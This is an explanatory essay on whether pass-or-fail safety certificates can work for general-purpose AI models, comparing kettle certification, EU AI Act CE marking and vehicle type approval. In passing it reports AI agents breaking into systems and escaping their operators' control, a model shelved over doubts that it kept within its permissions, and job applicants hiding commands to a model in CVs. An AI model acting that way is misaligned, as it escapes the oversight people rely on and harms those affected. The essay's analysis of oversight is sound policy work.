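# Pass-or-Fail Safety Certificates for General-Purpose AI Models

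## What a safety certificate says

A safety certificate is a signed statement that a specific object met a specific requirement when somebody examined it by a specific method. Lifts, aircraft and kitchen appliances have them. In 2026 several prominent figures in artificial intelligence proposed that the most capable AI models should also have to pass an examination before release. This is harder to arrange for a general-purpose model than for a product with one job, like a kettle. A model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT can write software, explain a blood test or negotiate a refund, and its developers do not know most of what customers will ask it to do.

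A certificate is a statement and does not itself give permission to sell or use a product. That permission is called an approval or a licence, and an authority may make it depend on a certificate or decide on other grounds. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal or technical requirements. It can involve laboratory tests, document review, a factory visit, or some mixture of these.

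### Models and systems

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Customers almost always use the model as part of an AI system, which also includes an interface, standing instructions, tools (such as a web browser or a payment account), permissions and safeguards. The same weights can run a homework helper for children and an agent that administers a company's servers. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.

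Some dangers come from the model itself and are present in every product that uses it. If the weights encode how to write a working computer virus, every system built on them starts with that ability. Whether a user can get the model to produce the virus, and whether the system can then launch it at a live target, depends on filters and permissions that someone else may have set up. Microsoft's policy framework *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) places much of the protection outside the model. Microsoft wants every agent to have a distinct identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task, with external controls to enforce those limits. For high-consequence systems, it also wants a "safety brake" that can pause or terminate them. An examiner who received only the weights could not check any of these protections.

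### Who examines, and who insists on it

In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own model. This can lead a maker to hold back a model. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests raised doubts about whether the model followed users' instructions and kept within its permissions, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The maker knows the model best and has the fullest access to it, but it also loses the most money if the model fails, and outsiders usually have to take its word that the model passed.

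Third-party assessment, in which an organisation outside the developer does the work, can take many forms. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The article describes proposals for independent audits of particular uses, private assessors who would certify models against specific claims or requirements, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders who would work inside AI companies. Several US bills and state laws take up the idea of private assessors, calling them independent verification organisations. The Center does not oppose any of these approaches in principle, but it warns that a badly designed scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people.

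A certificate may also be voluntary or mandatory. Germany's GS mark for household appliances is voluntary. A maker can sell kettles without it, but pays an authorised outside body for it because shops and buyers look for it. A buyer therefore learns little from a missing mark, since the product may have failed or the maker may never have applied. A mandatory certificate removes that doubt, but a law then has to define what the product must satisfy, and a bad definition binds everyone. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center, its scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

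The last distinction is whether a certificate covers a product or the way a company works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. An auditor can certify a company against it without running any models. Such a certificate has one advantage for AI, which is that a company's procedures change more slowly than its models. But a company can follow sound procedures and still release a dangerous model. This is roughly why the international rules for bodies that certify management systems forbid the use of those bodies' marks on products.

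Proposals for AI often mix tests of the model with requirements for the company that makes it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay, the Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calls for a new body to test models. He also wants the leading laboratories to vet key personnel, keep strong internal cybersecurity and fund safety research properly.

### The sentence with its blanks

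All of these varieties fit one sentence:

> [A body], having examined [an object] by [a method] on [a date], states that it meets [a requirement] under [conditions] until [an expiry].

For an electric kettle the blanks fill up without much trouble. The laboratory and the kettle in this example are invented, but the standard is real:

> Laboratory L tested the 1.7-litre kettle K under IEC 60335-2-15 on 3 March 2026 and states that the kettle meets that standard in household use on a 220–240 volt supply until 2 March 2031.

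IEC 60335-2-15, the international safety standard for household appliances that heat liquids, supplies both the method and the requirement. The laboratory measures how much current leaks to the parts a person can touch, lets water spill over the appliance, runs it empty to see whether it overheats, and compares each result with a limit set by the standard. The conditions come from the kettle's intended purpose, which is the use its provider states for it. A GS certificate may run for at most five years.

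A certificate like this can mislead in two ways. The first is a false pass, where the laboratory overlooks a fault, such as a faulty cut-out switch, and passes a kettle that does not meet the standard. The second is false assurance, where someone is more confident than the evidence supports. For example, the owner of a kettle that meets the standard may conclude from the mark that it is safe to leave within a toddler's reach. This can happen even if the laboratory makes no mistake.

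Now put a general-purpose model in place of the kettle.

A certificate's issuing body and date are easy to fill in, but the body may not have the skill, access and independence to do the job. Hassabis thinks the testing body he proposes would need substantial money, most of it probably from industry, to attract good people and pay for computing power.

Specifying what a certificate covers is only partly easy. A laboratory tests a few kettles and trusts the factory to make the rest alike, whereas every copy of a model's weights can be identical to the tested copy, and anyone with the file can check this. But the public uses whole systems built around the weights. A certificate for the weights alone leaves out the tools, permissions and filters on which much of the danger depends. If the certificate names a whole system instead, it covers only that product, not the thousands of others that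 use the same model.

A certificate can name a collection of tests as its method, but no such collection is as settled as the kettle standard. Hassabis says his proposed body should revise its evaluations regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that are out of date or on which models already score near the maximum. He also wants it eventually to write its own tests and keep them from the laboratories, so that nobody can train a model specifically to pass them. Both proposals are sensible, but they mean that "passed the assessment" has no fixed meaning unless the certificate states which edition of the tests the examiners used.

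The requirement is difficult to specify. The word "safe" is not enough, and even the kettle's standard doesn't use it as a test but lists currents and temperatures. Hassabis lists cybersecurity, biological threats, attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and signs of deception as subjects to examine. He also calls for numerical thresholds, but these measure ability and determine which models count as "Frontier-class" and so need the examination. His essay gives no score that would separate a pass from a fail. Microsoft asks governments to "establish safety and robustness standards", which amounts to asking them to write the requirement.

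A certificate for a general-purpose model leaves the conditions of use empty almost by definition, because the developer has not confined the model to one intended purpose, such as a kettle has. The developer can prohibit uses in its terms of service, but a prohibition does not describe the setting in which the model will work, and the people who worry examiners most will ignore it. Somebody who builds a product on the model can state a purpose, an audience and a list of permissions, but the certificate would then cover an AI system rather than the model alone.

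A safety certificate for a model has no obvious expiry date. Weights do not wear out, so nobody can estimate a date from the model itself, as they could for a heating element. But the tests can become outdated. If they are revised quarterly, a pass from January could rest by summer on benchmarks that the examining body has dropped. People also find new ways to misuse a model after its release, and Hassabis allows for this by having laboratories work with his examining body on critical vulnerabilities discovered later.

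An honest attempt therefore comes out something like this:

> Institute I examined the weights of model M on 20 October 2026, using the October 2026 edition of its tests, and states that M meets ______ under ______ until ______.

The institute could complete the sentence with a narrower claim. It could state that product P, with its filters switched on, gave a usable answer to fewer than one in a thousand test requests for help with nerve agents, and that the statement lapses when the tests or the filters change. A careful person could sign that statement, and it would be useful, but it claims much less than a member of the public would understand by "certified model".

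### Who is asking for certificates

The calls for testing, approval and standards in autumn 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems or escaped their operators' control. The people making these calls use the three terms more or less interchangeably, but they want different things.

At Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said that bigger ones could arrive within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He asked companies and governments for more effort, and added that regulation must leave room for AI's opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). In his July essay, he proposed a US standards body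 modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street firms under a federal regulator's oversight. Laboratories would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective and robust, passing it would become a condition of deployment in the United States for open and closed models from any country, though models behind the frontier would stay exempt. He told Axios that the timetable was "months" and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

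Hassabis wants a pass-or-fail certificate to become mandatory eventually, but only after the examination has been shown to work. He does not explain how this would be shown, and 30 days is a short time to examine a general-purpose model.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern neural networks, said on the 6 October episode of the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI should face at least the kind of requirement that new drugs do, according to IT之家. A drug's maker must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, which he said takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview, traces the idea to a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton had just attended, and takes its main point to be the burden of proof. Companies now release a model and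 then watch what happens, whereas an approval system would require them to gather evidence before release and submit it to independent evaluation. Hinton offered a guess that only a year or two remained before things got much worse.

The drug comparison works well for the burden of proof but much less well for what the developer would have to prove. The FDA judges a drug's safety for the uses, doses and patients on the label its maker proposes, so those conditions are specified before the review begins. A general-purpose model has no such label. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, an Entrepreneur magazine report on the proposal, raises the question of what it would take for a model to be approved.

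Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also in Dublin, told journalists that AI needed "real and effective safety standards" like those of other industries. In its December framework, the company goes further, saying that at the true frontier "government testing should be required before release". This testing would supplement the developer's own evaluation and assessment by qualified third parties, and outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. The argument for government testing is that frontier-defining models may have novel abilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially valuable for testing them.

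But Microsoft's framework would make testing compulsory without tying it to a single verdict. The results would inform decisions about which models may proceed, with which safeguards and within which limits, and the measures would escalate from requests for more information to restrictions on computing power. A model could therefore receive a list of conditions instead of a pass. The framework comes closest to an ordinary certificate in its pages on international cooperation, which call for governments to recognise one another's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". That would spare developers a separate examination in every country, but governments would first have to agree on the requirements and methods, which the kettle laboratory can specify by citing a standard.

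## How CE marking works under the EU AI Act, and where it stops

The CE mark on an electric kettle sold in the European Union is the maker's statement that the kettle meets the EU rules that apply to it. The mark is valid in every member state, so the maker does not have to repeat the examination in each one. In 2024 the EU extended this arrangement to artificial intelligence. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires a CE mark on high-risk AI systems but provides none for general-purpose models.

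The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the "Digital Omnibus", amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties before they took effect. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended Act.

Suppose a firm, F, sells employers a tool, T, that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. F pays a developer, D, for access to a general-purpose model, M, rather than training its own, and adds standing instructions, a page for uploading CVs and a screen that shows the ranking.

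### What the tool is for

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, so F is the provider of T and D is the provider of M. The procedure starts from T's intended purpose, which F writes and which must cover the context and conditions of use. F cannot call T a "document assistant" in the manual and advertise it as a way to rank job applicants, because the manual and the sales material both count towards the intended purpose.

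This purpose helps determine whether T is high-risk, which data F should test it on, how accurate it has to be, and which later changes require a new assessment. F must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might reject the bottom half of the ranking without opening any of the CVs, even though the instructions call for a recruiter to review it.

Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Annex III lists uses of AI, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. T falls under Annex III because it is an employment tool.

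Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. T would not be exempt, even if F argued that it only prepares for a recruiter's assessment. T uses personal data to predict how well somebody will do a job, which is profiling, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that only converted CVs to a common layout would probably be exempt, but its provider would still have to document why it considers the tool exempt and register it in an EU database.

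### Requirements without pass marks

A high-risk system must meet Articles 8 to 15. Applied to T, they come to roughly this:

| Article | Requirement | What F has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Compliance in light of the purpose and the state of the art | Read every other requirement with the ranking of applicants in mind |
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | List the ways T could harm applicants, reduce them and test the result |
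| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Use CVs like those T will meet, from the same countries and occupations |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file from which an authority could check T |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Record enough to trace a bad ranking afterwards |
| 13 | Instructions for use | Tell employers how accurate T is and where it is likely to fail |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, override and stop T |
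| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure errors, and stop applicants from hiding commands to the model in their CVs |

None of these articles sets a pass mark. The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The system's accuracy must be "appropriate", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". A laboratory testing a kettle doesn't have to make such judgements, because its standard specifies how much current may leak.

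EU product law deliberately leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards. Under Article 40, if F follows a European standard whose reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that T meets the requirements the standard covers. F may show compliance another way, but then it has to make the whole case itself. If the standards bodies refuse the work, deliver it late or don't adequately address fundamental rights, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can write "common specifications" that create the same presumption.

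A document of this kind can be very exact. In their Carnegie Endowment article *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) describe the Commission's specification for medical tests that detect HIV or the Covid-19 virus. The specification sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test, what the experimenters must record and what score is good enough. For a tool like T, they suggest that the Commission could require further investigation if scores consistently differ by 20 per cent between groups, such as men and women. A lower threshold might suit a system that controls access to medical care.

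The number is only their illustration of the kind of limit that is missing. They put the suggestion to the Commission because the people who write European standards were reluctant to set such limits, feeling they had neither the expertise nor the authority to decide how much unequal treatment the law tolerates. Engineers can measure when a kettle's surface becomes hot enough to burn skin, but how much disparity in a ranking is acceptable is partly a political question, so a standards committee is an odd place to settle it.

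### Who does the checking

F itself examines T before T goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page on its help site for the Act, explains that providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones must follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. F checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares T's technical file with the requirements, and confirms that it developed T in the way the file describes. F may hire an auditor, but the auditor's opinion has no formal role in the CE marking.

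Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products before sale. For products under Annex I, providers follow the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added.

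Oddly, if standards are late, an outside examiner must assess the face-recognition system, yet F still examines T itself, with little more exact than the wording of the Act to measure it against. The Commission can change this by extending the notified-body procedure to employment tools and the other Annex III uses. In deciding, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

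A notified body's examination would be much more thorough. According to *Annex VII* of the Act, as reproduced online by Springlex, the body assesses the provider's quality management system and then the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and testing data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The procedure is therefore mainly a review of documents, and the body may never examine the trained model directly.

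If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system, gives the examiner's conclusions and sets out any conditions. Under Article 44, the certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I product, and the provider can have it extended after a reassessment. The body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements. If the system fails the assessment, the body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons.

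### What T's CE mark states

After internal control, F draws up an EU declaration of conformity. By doing so it takes responsibility for T's compliance, and it must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. F then adds the CE mark, which for an online product can be a digital mark that users can easily reach from the interface. Written out in full, T's mark amounts to this:

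> Firm F examined tool T by internal control on 14 January 2028 and states that T meets Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act when employers use it to rank job applicants as its instructions describe.

Only F makes this statement. The Commission has not tested T, no national authority has approved it, and D has not vouched for it. An informed buyer can tell this from the mark, because a notified body's identification number would follow the letters "CE" if one had taken part in the assessment. The statement also has no expiry date, because the four-year limit applies to notified bodies' certificates and T has none.

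The statement also does not mean that T picks better employees than a recruiter would. F could find that T is only moderately accurate, conclude in good faith that this is appropriate for a first sorting of CVs, declare the accuracy figure in the instructions and affix the mark. An authority might later disagree, after the employer has already bought the tool.

F must register itself and T in the EU database before the first sale. An importer or distributor that brings T to market must check the mark and the paperwork but need not test the tool. After the sale, F must collect and review employers' experience with T under a monitoring plan. It must also report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall T if the tool stops complying. Employers must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk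 system at the workplace.

### When a change needs a new assessment

The provider must repeat the procedure after a substantial modification to the system. A modification is substantial if it happens after sale, was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For example, if the provider starts selling the system for a new purpose, such as choosing whom to promote, the original assessment no longer fits.

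A new version of M is a harder case because T's rankings might change even though its purpose would not. If F had planned for updates in its original assessment, the change would not count as a substantial modification. The Act also excludes changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. If F had planned nothing, the answer would depend on whether the new version affected compliance, and under internal control F would judge that itself. A provider with a notified body's certificate must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to issue a supplement or require a new assessment.

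Customers can also become providers without meaning to. Under Article 25, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore have to complete the same full procedure as F.

### Why the model underneath gets no mark

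The formal reason M cannot carry the CE mark is that the mark is for AI systems, and the Act, too, separates models from AI systems. *Recital 97*, in the Act's explanatory preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes this distinction clear.

There is also a practical reason for this. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and F has to choose test thresholds that suit that purpose. D could measure how well M does a thousand things, but without an intended purpose, D could not work out how well M needs to do them.

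D has other duties instead. Under Article 53, it must document how it trained and tested M, give information to firms that build on M, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. If M is in this class, Article 55 also requires D to evaluate M, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect M against theft and intrusion.

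Developers can rely on a Code of Practice, which includes tiers of risk, to show that they comply with these duties. The Omnibus notes that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard for models would create one, since Article 40 covers models as well as systems, but a model that followed the standard would still not get a CE mark. The closest thing to a public label is the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish, and being on that list is unlikely to help promote a model.

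The Commission can also act after a model is released. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and Article 93 lets it call on the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, but it has no procedure for approving a model. If a model stays on the market without interference, the Commission may have examined it and been satisfied, or may never have examined it.

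### What F has to take on trust

F signs for the whole of T, although much of what T does comes from M. Article 53 entitles F to documentation that should explain M's abilities and limits, subject to protection of D's trade secrets. Article 25 requires F and D to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that F needs. Its text now names AI models among the things a supplier may provide, and the European Union's Omnibus made a breach of the duty to agree punishable by a fine.

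This arrangement has gaps. If F had started from D's finished chatbot and turned it into a hiring tool, Article 25 would normally oblige D to hand over documents, disclose known failures and give access for testing. D does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, also do not have to give builders the Article 53 documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The Act still requires a written agreement with the supplier of an open general-purpose model, but a firm that downloaded the model may struggle to find anyone willing to sign one.

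Training data is the most awkward part. Article 10 requires suitable data for training, validation and testing. F has chosen its own test CVs, but it did not choose the text from which M learned to associate names, schools and career breaks with good or bad employees. If Article 10 covers that text, F is vouching for data it has never seen. F might argue that it trained nothing, and that the article applies only to its tests, as it does for systems that use no model training. In that case, nobody has checked whether M's training data is suitable for hiring. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply with part of Article 10 if its provider has trained and tested it on data from the intended setting, but F can do only the testing.

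F would get its best evidence by testing T as a whole. It could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare their ranks. This would measure something that matters to applicants, and F would not need D's secrets to do it. If the ranks differed, F could not retrain M, so it would have to change its instructions to M, filter M's inputs, ask D for help or buy a different model.

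D could avoid some of these problems by selling its own hiring tool. D would then have both sets of duties, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would supervise the tool and the model together. With T, national authorities supervise F, while the Commission alone is responsible for M. But D's tool would still go through internal control, so one company would have the information, but no outside body would examine the tool before sale.

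### Where the scheme stands

None of this binds F yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Omnibus, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as T (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The high-risk duties have no enforcement record because they do not apply yet. In early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers over models for only four months.

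The postponement came with an exemption for older products. If F puts T on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling T without a new assessment until it makes a significant change to the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) So in 2028 an employer may compare two similar hiring tools, one with a CE mark and one lawfully without, and the missing mark will mean only that the second tool is older. F will also have a reason to argue that replacing M is not a significant change.

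Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The Omnibus says that standards, common specifications and other guidance were not available in time, and that member states were slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements. It does not name a finished standard that F could rely on or say how many notified bodies there are. Orrick also describes technical standards as a major difficulty. The new law calls for standards that would cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, which should eventually save companies work but gives the standards bodies another task.

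The pool of examiners is also still forming. Bodies that already assess medical devices, lifts and similar products can check the AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. The list of codes that describes what each body is competent to assess dates only from July 2026. It has an entry for generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. "Agentic AI" comes under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

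### Can product-safety law take in general-purpose AI?

The Act's drafters evidently thought CE marking could work for general-purpose AI systems, up to a point. The argument is that people use models through products, and each product has a provider who can test it for a stated purpose and answer for the result. Anyone who changes the purpose takes over that responsibility. The list of codes for notified bodies includes one for general-purpose systems, which suggests that lawmakers expect these outside examiners to be able to assess such products. To help them, Pouget and Zuhdi recommend writing separate standards for different uses, so that a translation service and a driverless car do not have to share a definition of accuracy.

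Pouget and Zuhdi report that some standards organisations suggested the EU should not use its traditional product-safety framework if the requirements involved "subjective testing" while the law demanded a high degree of certainty. Their difficulty was partly technical. An engineer can check each component of ordinary software and then check how the components work together. A machine-learning model cannot be divided into components this way, so the examiner has to rely on tests of its behaviour, which are a poor guide to situations the tests did not include. The main international standard for safety-related software recommended against using AI in safety-critical systems. When the Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated the maturity and detail of all of them as middling or poor.

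That evidence dates from March 2024 or earlier, and a good standard could have appeared since. The 2026 postponement suggests that the problem was real, although slow governments share the blame. I don't conclude from it that a standard for hiring tools is impossible. A standard could specify which groups to compare, how many CVs to use and what difference in rank is too large. F would then at least know what it was signing, even though people would disagree about the last number.

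The more serious objection is that examining products one by one can miss dangerous abilities of the model inside them. F's risk assessment deals with recruiters and applicants. Nobody assessing a hiring tool would think to ask whether its model can help write a computer virus, and careful assessments of many other products might all omit the question for the same reason. The Act leaves such abilities to the developer's own evaluation under Article 55 and to the Commission's powers after release. The CE procedure could work reasonably well for T once a standard sets numerical requirements, but it provides no basis for assessing M itself.

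The rule that purpose comes first has one recent exception. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited the sale of AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, and also any system without reasonable and adequate safeguards from which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A provider cannot avoid the ban by stating a different purpose. An examiner could test a general-purpose image generator for compliance, because the ban specifies the output to look for. Somebody would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and lawmakers would need to write a similar rule for every other harm they wanted tested.

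## How type approval works for cars and aircraft

F can examine its own hiring tool and put a CE mark on it, but a carmaker in the EU needs a public authority's approval before it sells the first car. In this procedure, called type approval, the authority examines a design, or "type", and its approval covers every unit the maker builds to that design. Aviation regulators approve airliners in much the same way. Most people who want governments to examine AI models before release have something like this in mind.

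### From application to certificate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out the procedure for cars. The maker applies to the authority of one member state, and can choose the one it expects to be most lenient. If that authority refuses, or the maker withdraws its application, the maker cannot apply for the same type in another member state. This stops makers from applying in one country after another until one approves.

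The application includes an information folder with drawings, photographs, data and a document that identifies the type in detail. The authority may inspect any of the car's software and algorithms that it considers necessary, and can require the maker to explain them well enough for its staff to decide which tests to run. A notified body under the AI Act has weaker powers, since it can examine a model's parameters only after other means have failed.

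A technical service, a laboratory designated by the authority, then tests cars that represent the type. The requirements come from a long list of laws on matters such as brakes, lights and exhaust gases, many of them UN regulations. Where the rules give a range for a test condition, the laboratory may choose any value within it, so the maker cannot tune the car to a single value. For some requirements, the authority may accept a computer simulation instead of a physical test. The authority also checks that the maker's factories can keep building the car as approved.

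Under Article 26, the authority must refuse to certify a type of car that meets all the requirements but "nonetheless presents a serious risk to safety". The requirements are therefore a minimum, and the law provides for gaps in them.

If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate for the design, with the test results attached and any restrictions stated. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car, stating that the car matches the approved type.

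### After the approval

The authority takes samples from production at least once every three years, unless the rules set another interval. The European Commission also tests cars, and is not allowed to use the laboratory that did the original tests.

If the maker changes anything recorded in the file, it must tell the authority without delay. The authority may revise the file if the car still complies and no test needs repeating. It may also extend the approval, with new tests where necessary, or require an application for a new type. F would make this decision itself if it replaced the model inside its hiring tool.

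A car's approval normally has no fixed expiry date. For a passenger car, the authority checks the type against current law seven years after the last update to the file. The approval lapses before then if new mandatory rules apply that the type cannot meet, or if the maker obtained it with falsified results. The authority can withdraw an approval if the factory stops building the car as approved. An authority in another country may refuse to recognise an approval that it thinks breaks the regulation. If the two authorities disagree, the Commission decides.

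### Software that drives

Of the products that have been through type approval, driving software is the closest to an open-ended AI system. It has only one task, but no list of tests can cover every situation that arises on the road. Regulators first dealt with this by limiting the conditions in which the software could operate. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for, including roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. The UN's first rule for automated lane-keeping, adopted in 2020, allowed it only up to 60 km/h, on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. Later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

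Approval is also possible when a human stays in charge. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems, which may steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, which also works in busy city traffic.

The examination took more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it included over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, some of them in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system, compared it with data from recent Teslas without the system, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports more than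 400 separate requirements.

Even so, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, an article on the German technology site Notebookcheck, the system did not fully meet Regulation 171. The approval therefore relies on Article 39 of the EU regulation, which makes an exception for new technology. The maker must explain which rule its design cannot satisfy and present tests that prove "at least an equivalent level of safety". A national authority can then grant provisional approval for its own territory, which other countries may accept, while the Commission and the member states decide whether to approve the technology for the whole EU.

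In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in its later explanation it claimed only that the system is "at least as safe as" the others, which is all that Article 39 requires. Both times, it cited the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. RDW therefore approved a combination of software and an attentive human, whose safety depends on how well the car keeps the human attentive.

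Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the European version of Tesla's driver monitoring works. In September a US congressman asked the American road-safety regulator whether the monitoring works, after someone filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, also reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file behind the European approval sealed. The films do not show that the European version fails, because RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says the American and European software are not comparable. The file contains the evidence that would settle the question, but RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish.

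Regulation 171 also requires makers to report safety-critical incidents and, at least once a year, the system's performance, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). For now, RDW requires the regular report from Tesla every month. RDW says nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. That is mildly reassuring at best. Dutch traffic kills about five people per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary cars would probably have covered that distance without a death too.

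The sharpest dispute was over a function that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. RDW had approved the system with this function. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that it broke both sets of rules. Tesla later asked for changes, and on 3 November RDW approved a maximum of 10 per cent, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Jakobi reports that the margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Tesla also changed the system's name from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving".

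Twelve other countries have accepted the Dutch approval. On 15 December 2026 the member states may vote on extending it to the whole EU, which requires the support of at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the population. France had raised concerns about speed and driver monitoring but now says it will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals end after six months. Even after months of laboratory work, RDW faced an argument about what the rules allow, because an approval of this kind is partly a technical finding and partly a political decision.

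### The new UN rules for driverless cars

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's certificates. The other is for a wider group that includes the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months (United Nations notice, 2026), so nobody can hold an approval under it before 2027.

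These rules require the maker to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, rather than trying to list every situation on the road. The maker does this in a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that follows vehicle regulation, summarizes the main elements of the wider text: a safety-management system inside the company; tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; and monitoring after the cars go into service.

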